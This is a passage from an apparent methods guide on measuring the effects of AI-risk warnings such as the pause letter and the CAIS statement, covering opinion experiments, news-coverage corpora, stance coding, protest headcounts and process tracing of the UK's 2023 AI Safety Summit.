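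The follow-ups make it less likely that a demand effect explains the whole result. People answered them without seeing the op-ed again, and each op-ed barely affected opinions on the other subjects. Coppock and colleagues suggest that an op-ed brings certain considerations to mind, an effect that fades within days, and also gives people information, which they keep. If so, the effect of a frightening sentence with no new information may fade faster than that of a detailed argument. The CAIS statement is only one sentence, but its list of signatories was new information to many people.

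Predicting a message's longer-term effect requires knowing whether the decline really stops. A message that raises concern by 5 points will still have an effect of 2.5 points after three months if half the effect lasts indefinitely, but only about 0.6 points if the effect halves every month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that persuasion by people and by AI systems had faded substantially within months, and that an effect on charitable donations was no longer detectable at follow-up. Effects on actions may therefore fade differently from effects on opinions, so an experiment on AI warnings should measure both.

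### Messages that people don't have to read

Survey participants read what researchers put in front of them, whereas newspaper readers skip most of the page, so a message can have a much larger effect in a survey than in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use as they liked. For one group, the chatbot argued against the person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation inside a survey. Compared with people whose final conversation was about autumn, this group's opinion moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

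Only 60 percent of the first group had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an average effect of about 0.057 standard deviations among those people. This is only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. A passing remark probably persuades less than a full argument. Some of the earlier influence may also have faded before the last survey, whereas people in the open conversation answered right after it ended.

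A resignation that stays in the news for a week reaches people more forcefully than a chatbot's passing remark, so campaigners shouldn't divide every survey result by ten. But Velez and colleagues show that the correction can be large enough to make an impressive effect barely detectable.

Outside experiments, readers also encounter opposing arguments. Coppock and colleagues point out that newspapers often print opposing pieces together, while their participants read only one, and they say their estimates may be an upper bound. The pause letter's critics were in the news within two days. A more realistic experiment would have four groups, which would read the letter, the critics' reply, both, or neither. Suppose the letter alone raises concern by 5 points, but reading both raises it by only 1. The 5-point figure would describe the letter's effect before the critics replied, so the 1-point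 figure would be a better guide to its effect a few days later.

### From one reader to a whole country

The effect on national opinion depends on how many people read the piece as well as how much it persuades them:

national shift = share who read it × effect on readers × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose that 10 percent of adults read an op-ed, that it raises the share of readers who are concerned about AI by 5 points, and that half the effect lasts:

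0.10 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points

In a country with 260 million adults, a rise of 0.25 percentage points means 650,000 more people are concerned. Yet if about 45 percent of adults are concerned, pollsters would need to interview about 620,000 people before the op-ed and another 620,000 afterwards to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. If their survey weights were as uneven as YouGov's, they would need about a million people each time.

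Two ordinary polls of 1,100 people would be almost useless for detecting the op-ed's effect. They would show a significant change about 5.1 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if nobody had read it. Even if every adult in the country read it, the immediate rise of 5 points would fall just short of the 5.3 points needed to detect a change with two such polls. A message can therefore work well in an experiment and produce no detectable change in the polls without either result being wrong.

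Assuming a reach of 10 percent of adults is also optimistic. Coppock and colleagues estimate that even the most widely shared op-ed reaches about 0.2 percent of American adults. If 10 percent of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points. Yudkowsky's op-ed probably reached more people through the coverage it received, but most of them heard only a sentence or two about it and did not read the argument the Observatory tested.

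The calculation also assumes that the people who read a piece respond like the average participant in an experiment. The Harvard survey suggests that newcomers respond most, and newcomers are probably the least likely to seek out an article about AI. Here is an invented case with the same overall averages as before:

| | Share of adults | Share who read it | Effect on readers | Added to national concern |
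|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to the subject | 80% | 5% | +6 points | 0.24 points |
| Already familiar | 20% | 30% | +1 point | 0.06 points |

An experiment on a representative sample would find an average effect of 5 points, and 10 percent of adults would read the piece, which implies an immediate national shift of 0.50 points. But the actual shift is 0.30 points, because the people who read the piece move by only 3 points on average. If half of that shift lasts, it is 0.15 points instead of 0.25. The actual shift can also be larger than the experiment implies, for example when a television program brings the subject to people who never read about AI.

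Readers may also tell their friends, which would make the national effect larger than the formula predicts. The effects of several warnings can add up, but twelve op-eds that each shift opinion by 0.25 points will shift it by less than 3 points in total if the same people keep reading them. A campaign could benefit from 650,000 newly concerned people even though polls can't detect the change. If one in a hundred joined its mailing list, it would gain 6,500 names.

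## Measuring news coverage and mobilization

An op-ed can win a campaign 6,500 new supporters without changing any poll results. Analysts can detect such gains by counting news stories, marchers and new members directly. Sampling error is less of a problem than in polls because analysts can often count every one. But a count alone doesn't show how many stories or marchers there would have been without the warning.

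News coverage matters because most people hear of a warning through it, and because it affects how important they think the issue is. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes Swedish research by Shehata and Strömbäck, who found that issues with more coverage in the traditional news media tended to become more important to the public over time.

### Building a corpus

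A *corpus* is a collection of texts gathered by fixed rules, so that somebody else could gather the same one. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, wanted the stories that ordinary readers saw in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. They took a list of the 25 most visited English-language news sites, dropped those that require a subscription, and searched the remaining 18 for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Machine Learning". The searches returned 15,539 articles, which they then cleaned:

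- 132 were not in English.
- 4,827 were duplicates or near-duplicates.
- 4,525 did not mention AI in the article itself, only elsewhere on the page.
- 6,055 remained.

So about 60 percent of the search results did not belong in the corpus. Counting every result would have partly measured how often websites put links to AI stories beside articles about something else.

Passing mentions cause a similar problem. Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles with the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence". They read them all and kept only the 74 that were really about AI. One dropped article was about military research and named AI as one field among several. Passing mentions probably became more common after ChatGPT, so a count that included them would exaggerate how much the debate had grown.

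If forty newspapers print the same agency story about a letter, one journalist decided to write it but forty audiences could read it. The analyst should therefore remove duplicates to measure journalists' interest and keep them to measure how many people the story could have reached. Neither count measures how many people read the story. View counts, such as the 100 million for Coxon's resignation post, come closer but also have problems.

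The choice of sites also matters. Ryazanov and colleagues left out the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* because of their paywalls. That is reasonable for a study of what most people read, but not of what members of Congress read. They also mention signs that Google favors recent pages, which would make coverage appear to grow even if it hadn't. They don't think this seriously distorted their results.

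### Counting against a control topic

Suppose newspapers ran 20 stories about AI and extinction in the week before the pause letter and 100 in the week after. Some of the rise might have happened anyway, because GPT-4 had come out two weeks earlier. As with polls, an analyst can allow for this with a *control topic* such as student cheating with chatbots. Suppose stories about cheating rose from 50 to 100.

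The control topic gained 50 stories, and it also doubled. The analyst has to decide which of these facts to apply to the extinction stories:

letter's effect if GPT-4 adds the same number to each topic = 100 − (20 + 50) = 30 stories

letter's effect if GPT-4 multiplies each topic equally = 100 − (20 × 2) = 60 stories

Multiplication is usually more realistic, because a newspaper that puts more reporters on AI will publish more stories about every side of it. But this choice doubles the estimate, so the analyst should choose before seeing the counts.

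The letter may also reduce coverage of the control topic. If editors dropped 20 stories about cheating to make room for the letter, there would otherwise have been 120, which is 2.4 times as many as before. Extinction stories would then have risen to 48 without the letter, so its effect was 52 stories instead of 60.

### Stance and sentiment

A campaigner also wants to know whether the stories supported the warning. That depends on their *stance*, which *Stance Detection* (2023) defines as how someone would answer a proposition. Many researchers measure *sentiment*, which is easier to compute but which the paper defines as positive or negative emotional valence. In the paper's example, a person who is "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" expresses positive sentiment but a negative stance towards Trump.

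Warnings about AI usually produce the opposite combination, because people who believe them are likely to sound frightened. In September 2026 a London newspaper ran *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Most of the story is about Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, who talks about swarms of AI agents taking down power plants. Only a sentence or two covers people who suspect a marketing ploy. Three days later, a conservative American website published *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026).

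The simplest sentiment tools work from lists of words:

score = (positive words − negative words) / all words

Suppose the tool lists "extinction", "fear" and "panic" as negative and "boost" as positive. Foot's headline has six words and scores (1 − 2) / 6 = −0.17. Eastman's has eleven and scores (0 − 1) / 11 = −0.09. Both scores are negative, and Foot's sympathetic headline scores worse than Eastman's mocking one. An analyst who used this tool to look for a backlash would treat the sympathetic headline as stronger evidence of one.

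More sophisticated tools analyze whole sentences, but they would still measure sentiment rather than stance. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) lists several studies that treated the two as the same, including one of the 2013 Australian election that overlooked people who expressed support in negative language. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) reports that even activists' posts are mostly neutral in tone, since much of what they publish is news about events.

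To code stance, the analyst names a target and marks each text as for it, against it or neither. A story about the pause letter needs at least two targets, because a columnist can accept that AI might cause extinction and still think a six-month pause is a bad idea. Whether the story treats the signatories as trustworthy is a separate question.

Two people should code the same texts independently, to show whether the instructions are clear. Their rate of agreement can be misleading when most texts are neutral. Suppose each coder marks 80 percent of stories "neither", 10 percent "for" and 10 percent "against", and they agree on 90 percent of them. If both had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66 percent. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, gives the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders achieved:

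kappa = (0.90 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.71

That is decent but less impressive than 90 percent. A language model can take over the coding once it matches the human coders on a sample. Bruinsma and colleagues briefly tried Gemma, one of Google's open models, and found its classification of risks unreliable. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so they are still worth considering, but this result is a reason to check them first.

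### AI in the news before and after the letters

Ryazanov and colleagues found that media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Coverage also focused more on experts and political leaders and linked AI more often with danger. The pause letter's supporters would hope to see these changes, but nearly two-thirds of the six months had passed before the letter made the news. The CAIS statement appeared one day before the period ended. The researchers do not claim to have shown what caused the changes.

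An analyst could learn more from the same corpus by dividing the later period at 29 March. The researchers used software that labels who does what in a sentence. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", for example, it marks a warning, with artists as the speakers and AI-generated images as the subject. The analyst could use these labels to count how often AI scientists were the speakers before and after the letter. A sudden rise in scientists' warnings about losing control of AI, without a similar rise in artists' warnings about copying, would point to the letter more than to ChatGPT as the cause.

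Bruinsma and colleagues also summarize a study by Xian and others of English-language news about generative AI. Coverage spiked around both major breakthroughs and policy debates, so neither alone explains all the coverage. Stories about regulation and security were more often neutral or negative than stories about business. For the reason just given, the negative tone of some regulation and security stories might mean that journalists took the warnings seriously, and so might the shift toward more negative headlines about AI after ChatGPT's launch.

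Swedish opinion pages offer some evidence on whether talk of extinction crowds present harms out of newspapers, a question that the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi left open. Bruinsma and colleagues, who counted a risk only if it was part of an article's main argument, saw a trend towards more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. Swedish editors almost certainly knew about the pause letter, because Max Tegmark, who initiated it, is prominent in the country's debate. The sample was only 74 articles, and present harms might have received even more space without the letter, but the letter clearly didn't crowd them out.

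Academics wrote 31 of those articles and politicians wrote 14. That fits the view that experts were leading the debate, although a count of published opinion articles doesn't show whom politicians listened to.

### An experiment with real news outlets

Journalists write about what already interests people, so when news stories and public discussion increase together, the discussion may have caused the stories. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading news outlets to publish stories at randomly chosen times.

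The study took nearly five years to arrange. For each experiment, two to five mostly small American outlets agreed to write about the same subject within a broad area such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose one for publication. In the other week the outlets carried on as usual, for comparison. A major event was equally likely to fall in either week, so the effects of such events would tend to cancel out over many repetitions. The researchers ran 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

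Twitter posts about the broad policy area rose by 19.4 percent on the first day, and the effect faded to about zero by the sixth. Over the week, the articles led to 13,166 extra posts, or 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume. Each experiment added only about three articles, so each article led to more than 4,000 posts. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved by 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' side. King and colleagues point out that people may have spoken up more without changing their minds.

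This makes it more plausible that coverage of the pause letter added to public discussion instead of merely reflecting it. The size of the effect is harder to apply to the letter. AI was not one of the eleven policy areas, and the researchers chose quiet weeks and avoided breaking news, whereas spring 2023 was a busy time for AI news. The letter had to compete with other AI stories, but it also reached an audience that was already interested, and either factor could have had the larger influence. The effect in the study also disappeared within a week, so a lasting rise in discussion would need a different explanation, such as further stories.

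A group that plans many op-eds could copy part of the design by pairing up suitable weeks and tossing a coin to decide which week in each pair gets the op-ed. It would learn very little from doing this with a single letter, because one busy news day could hide the letter's effect.

### What a headcount needs

Even a simple crowd count can take a lot of work to interpret, as the march through London's King's Cross on 28 February 2026 shows. PauseAI's press release put the crowd at more than 300. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gave an estimate of 300 at the peak and reported that Pull the Plug, the other main organizer, put the total for the whole day at 500. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer described marching with "thousands of other people".

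The first two figures are compatible, because people come and go during a march and the 500 also includes people at the discussion afterwards. The third is probably wrong. In Miller (2026), *One Year of PauseAI UK*, the director says his own figure of about 300 is highly uncertain, because nobody could see the whole crowd from one spot.

Three hundred people is far fewer than the tens of thousands who joined a far-right rally in London that May (Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *UK far-right group stages anti-immigration protest in London*), but many more than attended PauseAI's protest the previous summer, which drew a few dozen people by Transformer's account and about 75 by another. The comparison with the PauseAI protest is more useful because the organizers, city and cause were similar, though neither comparison shows whether warnings about AI had mobilized anyone.

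Pull the Plug campaigns about the harm AI is already doing, and Miller wrote that it and PauseAI turned out in equal numbers. A commenter on his post, Michael, therefore argued that only about 150 people had come to ask for a pause. That would mean turnout had doubled only once in eight months, from 75 to 150, instead of twice, from 75 to 300. Miller partly agreed, but he thought 150 was a bit low because many people supported both groups. He also noted that PauseAI's own sign-up page, which had 227 names, showed growth too.

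Transformer's reporter asked marchers why they had come. Many talked about data centers and water use, and a group of illustrators talked about the theft of their work. Other groups were holding protests against data centers across Britain the same weekend, so some of the turnout might have come from that campaign. The reporter had expected people to mention a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that had dominated the week's AI news, but those asked hadn't been following it. This is small but direct evidence that the dispute didn't drive turnout. Organizers could get better evidence by asking every tenth marcher what had brought them and when they first became worried.

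Organizing effort is another confounder. Miller explained an unusually small protest in February 2025 by saying that he had been busy and that attendance always depends strongly on the work put into organizing. A bigger crowd may therefore mean that the public is more worried or that the organizers had more time.

The protests that followed show how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of event:

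| Date | Place | Main organizers | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | about 300 at the peak |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | about two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | about 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | hundreds |

The San Francisco figure comes from Torrez (2026), *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*; the November figure from CiudadCCS, *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*; and the December figure from Mills (2026), *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. The San Francisco rally took place a week after Coxon's resignation, when AI was getting heavy news coverage. Anyone who looked only at that rally would conclude that the coverage had mobilized nobody.

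The November march is the better test because PauseAI UK had a record of earlier turnouts. Miller had estimated, very roughly, that its protests were doubling in size every seven months. Extending that trend from 300 people in February gives about 710 by 21 November, and extending it from 150 gives about 360. The march drew roughly 290 or 640 more people than those projections. Much besides any one warning happened in those nine months, and Miller said nobody should take the seven-month figure seriously as a specific number. Still, "from 300 to 1,000" overstates the gain, because Miller's trend, extended from 300, already accounts for more than half of that rise.

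### Members, money and letters

Going to a march takes a day, while joining a mailing list takes a few seconds. Foot reported in September 2026 that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 percent chance of human extinction. The news and the warnings came at the same time, so we can't tell how many sign-ups each caused. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than one in twenty of the new supporters can have attended the November march, even if everyone there was new.

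Earlier in the year, Miller counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. Numbers like these are a better guide to whether a gain lasts. Suppose a group normally gets 500 sign-ups a month and a tenth of them are still active six months later. After a famous warning it gets 10,000, but only 2 percent stay active:

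lasting gain = 10,000 × 0.02 − 500 × 0.10 = 150 active members

This gain would more than double a group of 100, but it is far smaller than the 9,500 extra names. Some of the 150 might have joined later in the year anyway. If monthly sign-ups fall below 500 after the rush, the warning partly just led people to sign up sooner.

Donations are a stronger sign of commitment, but they also depend on whether a group asks for them. PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year to run in early 2026. Its international parent had paid for all of it, and the British group had not sought its own donations until then. Any rise in its income that year would partly reflect that it had started asking, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. One rich donor can also give more than a thousand small ones, so the number of donors is usually a better measure of mobilization than the total donated.

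A campaign website can produce thousands of identical emails to legislators, so a better measure than the total is how many different constituents wrote to each legislator and how many used their own words. Events need a headcount too. PauseAI UK reported holding a film screening in Parliament, and when Michael asked how many politicians had come, Miller said he believed two members of parliament and one lord had, along with four or five staff.

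### Whether protests change anyone else

So far we have treated turnout as an outcome, a sign that earlier warnings moved people to act. A protest is also an advocacy episode itself and may change the minds of people who stay at home. This effect is hard to measure because large protests happen where a cause is already popular.

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies all over the United States. Rain kept people at home in some places. The researchers compared counties where it rained with counties that had a similar chance of rain that day but stayed dry, so that luck and not politics explained the difference in turnout. Then they could divide:

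votes per protester = difference in later votes / difference in turnout

If dry counties had, for example, 100 more protesters and 300 more Republican votes on average than rainy ones, each extra protester would have added three votes. The researchers estimated that the effect in the 2010 elections was well above one vote per protester. Dry places also had stronger local Tea Party groups afterwards, and their representatives in Congress voted more conservatively.

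The design assumes that rain on that day affected later votes only through the rallies, which is plausible for a single day a year and a half before an election. It is weaker in that one storm can cover many counties, so there are fewer independent comparisons than counties.

The Tea Party's first rallies seem to have built organizations that lasted, which is encouraging for AI campaigners. But the Tea Party had a major party to work through and an election to aim at. The study also can't be repeated with the King's Cross march, because a single march in one city on one day offers no difference in weather to compare. PauseAI would have to hold protests in hundreds of towns at once, and if each drew two dozen people, rain could hardly change turnout enough to matter.

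The style of a protest matters as well as its size. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people learned about protesters who either behaved moderately or did something extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property. Extreme actions reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for the cause itself in five. Participants seemed to find the actions immoral and so identified less with the protesters. This happened largely regardless of their earlier views.

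The dilemma is that extreme actions also attract attention. Suppose that 2 percent of the public hear about a polite march and become 1 point more supportive, while 30 percent hear about a blocked motorway and become 1 point less supportive. National support rises by 0.02 points after the march and falls by 0.3 after the blockade. The blockade might still do more to bring the issue to politicians' attention, so the choice depends on whether a campaign lacks support or salience. Campaigns about AI mostly lack salience, which makes extreme tactics more tempting. The King's Cross march briefly stopped traffic on a main road, which is much milder than the actions in these experiments, so the experiments give little reason to expect a backlash against the march.

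A radical group can also increase support for moderate groups in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, told some participants about a radical group in the climate or animal rights movement. Those participants became more supportive of a moderate group in that movement, apparently because it looked reasonable by contrast. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory by surveying 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a group opposed to new oil and gas projects, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much older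 and more moderate group.

The survey had a baseline but no comparison group, since the whole country could see the news. People who started following environmental stories that week might have warmed to Friends of the Earth even if they never compared it with Just Stop Oil. The experiments rule out that explanation, so the two studies are more convincing together than either is alone.

The experiments suggest that Yudkowsky's demand in March 2023 to shut everything down did not make the pause letter look moderate. Radical tactics produced that effect in the experiments, but a radical agenda did not, and Yudkowsky made his demand in an op-ed, which is not a radical tactic. The effect also depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. The British public has known Friends of the Earth for decades, but few people could name two organizations that warn about AI. If an AI group blocked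 a motorway, many might blame everyone who worries about extinction.

### Lessons from genetically modified crops

Some AI campaigners take hope from the European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops, which came before a halt in new approvals. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved, and from 1999 the Union stopped approving new GM crops for several years.

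Protests against GM crops were often small, but activists dressed as superheroes got plenty of press when they took over offices of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company. A small protest won't necessarily fail if journalists come. A small AI protest in London in May 2023 also got wide coverage, because Sam Altman of OpenAI was speaking at the venue and had met the prime minister the day before. Reporters were already interested in Altman, so the protesters can take credit only for the parts of the stories about them.

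The GM case has confounders, just as GPT-4 makes it hard to isolate the effect of the letters. Mad cow disease became a national scandal in Britain in March 1996, the same month that GM crops arrived in Europe, and scientists presented Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997. Neither had anything to do with the safety of GM food, but both probably made people more suspicious of it. The protesters may have turned a general unease into opposition to one product, or the unease may have been enough without them.

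AI campaigners may not be able to succeed the way GM food campaigners did either. Shoppers got little from GM food, so supermarkets lost almost nothing by dropping it, and their decision to drop it showed politicians what voters wanted. Hundreds of millions of people like using chatbots, and the companies that make them have been willing to lose money for years, so a boycott would put less pressure on them. The GM campaigners also had the support of Green parties in several governments, and any country could impose its own ban. But if one country banned training powerful AI systems, companies could still train them elsewhere.

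People also study the GM protests because those protests worked. A fair estimate of what small protests achieve would include forgotten campaigns against other technologies.

AI campaigners have allies inside the industry, whereas the GM campaigners had none inside Monsanto. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter of July 2026. A march that treats them as villains could drive away some of the movement's most useful allies, and counting marchers or news stories would not reveal that loss.

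## Tracing effects on policy

Wilson credits the pause letter with helping to bring about the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, but gives no evidence for the connection except that the summit came later. Because there is only one government to observe, the best test is *process tracing*, which means looking for the documents, dates and testimony we would expect to find if the causal claim were true.

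The analyst starts by writing out the chain of events that the claim requires, and then lists what each link would have left behind:

| Link | Possible traces |
|---|---|
| The prime minister's staff learn of the letter | Press summaries, emails |
| It makes them more worried about AI | Briefings that quote it, a change of tone between drafts |
| They decide on a summit because of that worry | Minutes, a dated proposal, testimony from people in the room |
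| Extinction gets onto the agenda | Draft agendas, invitations, speeches |

It is best to list the links before searching for evidence, because afterwards almost any document can look like support. Writing them out also discourages overconfidence, because an analyst who is 80 percent sure of each of the four links, given the ones before it, should be only 41 percent sure of the whole chain (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

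### Hoop tests and smoking guns

A *hoop test* checks for evidence that must exist if the claim is true. Failing the test rules the claim out, but passing it gives the claim little support. If Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had decided on a summit before anyone in government had heard of the letter, the letter could not have caused his decision. A *smoking-gun test* checks for evidence that would be unlikely to exist unless the claim were true, such as a memo that proposes a summit and gives the letter as the reason. Finding such a memo would strongly support the claim, but its absence would weaken the claim only slightly, because most decisions leave no such record.

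Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, notes that these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic. The strength of a find depends on its *likelihood ratio*:

ratio = chance of the find if the claim is true / chance of the find if the claim is false

As with placebo tests, multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

With invented chances, the two tests look like this:

| Test | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
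|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: staff knew of the letter before the decision | 99% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun: a memo gives the letter as the reason | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.8 |

Someone who starts at 50 percent would be about 95 percent sure after finding the memo. If they searched the files where it would be and didn't find it, they would still be about 45 percent sure. If nobody has searched those files, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

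Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, adds two other kinds of test. A *straw in the wind* test slightly favors one explanation, and a *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. According to BetterEvaluation, evaluators rarely have doubly decisive evidence. Evaluators can multiply the likelihood ratios from separate pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent, which a press release and a speech from the same office are not.

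### How Britain came to hold a summit

British policy has a good baseline. According to Punching Up's *The AI white paper explained* (2023), the government published its "pro-innovation" plans for AI on 29 March 2023, the same day the pause letter made the news. The letter therefore can't have influenced the plans, and GPT-4, released two weeks earlier, probably came too late to matter much either. The plans called for light-touch regulation. *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (Hayward, 2023) recounts that in the following months the government began telling journalists it would take a harder line. The pause letter and GPT-4 both came before this change, so both pass the hoop test on timing.

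The dates make it harder to credit the CAIS statement, published on 30 May, with prompting the UK's AI summit. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), already listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed, and described Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion. In 2026 Sunak told the podcast Tools and Weapons, in *AI's Mythos Moment*, that the three executives' visit was the "particular moment that led to the summit". He recalled telling his team the next day that world leaders needed a dedicated forum on AI.

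In Sunak's version, the executives came to warn him. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, who say he surprised the executives by bringing up the risks and invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning. Both versions put the idea of a summit before 30 May, so if they are right, the publication of the CAIS statement did not prompt it.

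*TIME*'s sources also recalled Sunak asking why the executives had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That describes the CAIS statement, but it came out six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen an advance copy, so the statement could have influenced him before the public knew of it. Or the sources may have mixed up two conversations, which would also make them unreliable about when the planning began. Sunak's briefing papers for 24 May would probably settle this.

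The UK government announced the summit on 7 June in a press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which mentioned near the top that "last week dozens of leading experts warned" of a danger comparable to pandemics or nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence that the warning prompted the summit, because a press officer would also want a topical reason for a summit that ministers had already chosen. If the chance of such a mention is 90 percent when the warning prompted the summit and 60 percent when it didn't, the mention is only 1.5 times as likely in the first case. The release also cites the G7 and the meeting with the executives.

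In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given on 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the CAIS statement's single sentence in full. He added that when so many of the technology's biggest developers warn of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to act. This is much better evidence that the statement influenced the summit's subject than that it led to the summit being held. A prime minister may be ridiculed for talking about human extinction, and hundreds of expert signatures give him some protection. Without them, he could still have cited the three executives, but he might well have said less.

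The statement could also have helped keep the summit plan from being dropped. Sunak remembers some anxiety inside government about whether Britain could organize a global summit in six months. A warning from hundreds of experts, published between the first idea and the announcement, might have quieted the doubters. Emails from those two weeks would show whether anyone used it to answer those doubts.

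The evidence that the pause letter affected British policy comes mostly from one outsider, Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to steer the European Union's AI law through its parliament. *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (ITPro Today, 2023) reports his view that Sunak only began sounding the alarm in earnest after the letter came out in March, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". Tudorache was right about the order of events, but he was not part of the British government's discussions, and Sunak's alarm also followed the release of GPT-4, which may also have prompted it.

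### Rival explanations

Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave Parliament a reason for it that did not mention the letters. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he said that existing systems had surprised their creators, and that companies would release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4. His silence about the letters is only weak evidence against their influence, because the committee had asked him to define safety, not to list influences. By his own account, he had joined the department ten weeks earlier, well after the summit's announcement.

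Private warnings are another possible cause. James Phillips, a former Downing Street adviser, writes in *Mind games* (2023) that his team often spoke with AI researchers, some of whom were frightened by what they were building. If officials had been hearing this for years, they may have learned little from public letters. But Phillips worked in Downing Street under an earlier prime minister, so someone would still have to show how his team's worries reached Sunak.

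Other explanations concern what Britain stood to gain. Joe White, the UK's technology envoy to the United States, told the same reporters Tudorache spoke to that Sunak had focused on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in the G7 and elsewhere. Critics thought he was courting technology companies and trying to improve his image before an election. Sunak did avoid strict rules, as the critics' explanation would lead us to expect, but a prime minister who sincerely feared both extinction and bad regulation would have done the same.

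These explanations can all be partly true, since rival explanations need not exclude each other, a point Collier credits to the political scientist Sherry Zaks in a 2019 addendum. Rising capabilities may explain why Sunak was interested in AI in 2023, and White's diplomatic reason may explain why Sunak focused on extinction rather than jobs. The executives' visit could even be one way the pause letter affected policy, if Sunak invited them because of the letter. So an analyst would want to know who asked for the meeting, when, and what reason they gave.

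On the evidence so far, the CAIS statement probably did not give Sunak the idea of a summit, but it probably made it easier for him to talk about extinction there. The pause letter may have contributed to the worry before the May meeting, though none of the participants quoted here says it did. GPT-4 would explain that worry nearly as well.

### Campaigners and politicians as witnesses

Testimony needs the same treatment as documents, which means asking how likely the witness would be to make the same claim if it were false.

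Campaigners want to believe that their work mattered, and they may need to convince donors of it. Suppose a campaigner would claim credit 95 percent of the time when a letter had worked and 80 percent of the time when it hadn't. The claim would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. A minister who disliked the organizers might admit their influence 30 percent of the time if it was real and invent it 3 percent of the time if it wasn't, which gives the admission a likelihood ratio of 10. Testimony against the speaker's interest is rare but worth looking for.

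Politicians' interests can shape their accounts too. Sunak now has paid advisory jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft, and *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026) describes his preparations for AI as something of a legacy. He gave his account of the summit to Microsoft's Brad Smith. That account, in which responsible executives raise a warning and a decisive prime minister acts on it the next morning, suits both men. It may still be true, but he gave it three years after the event. His speech of October 2023, given before he had either job, is better evidence of how he justified the policy at the time.

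Politicians may also fail to notice what influenced them. If an adviser read the pause letter in March and pressed for a meeting in May, Sunak could remember only the meeting. Interviews should therefore include junior staff, who choose what the prime minister reads.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

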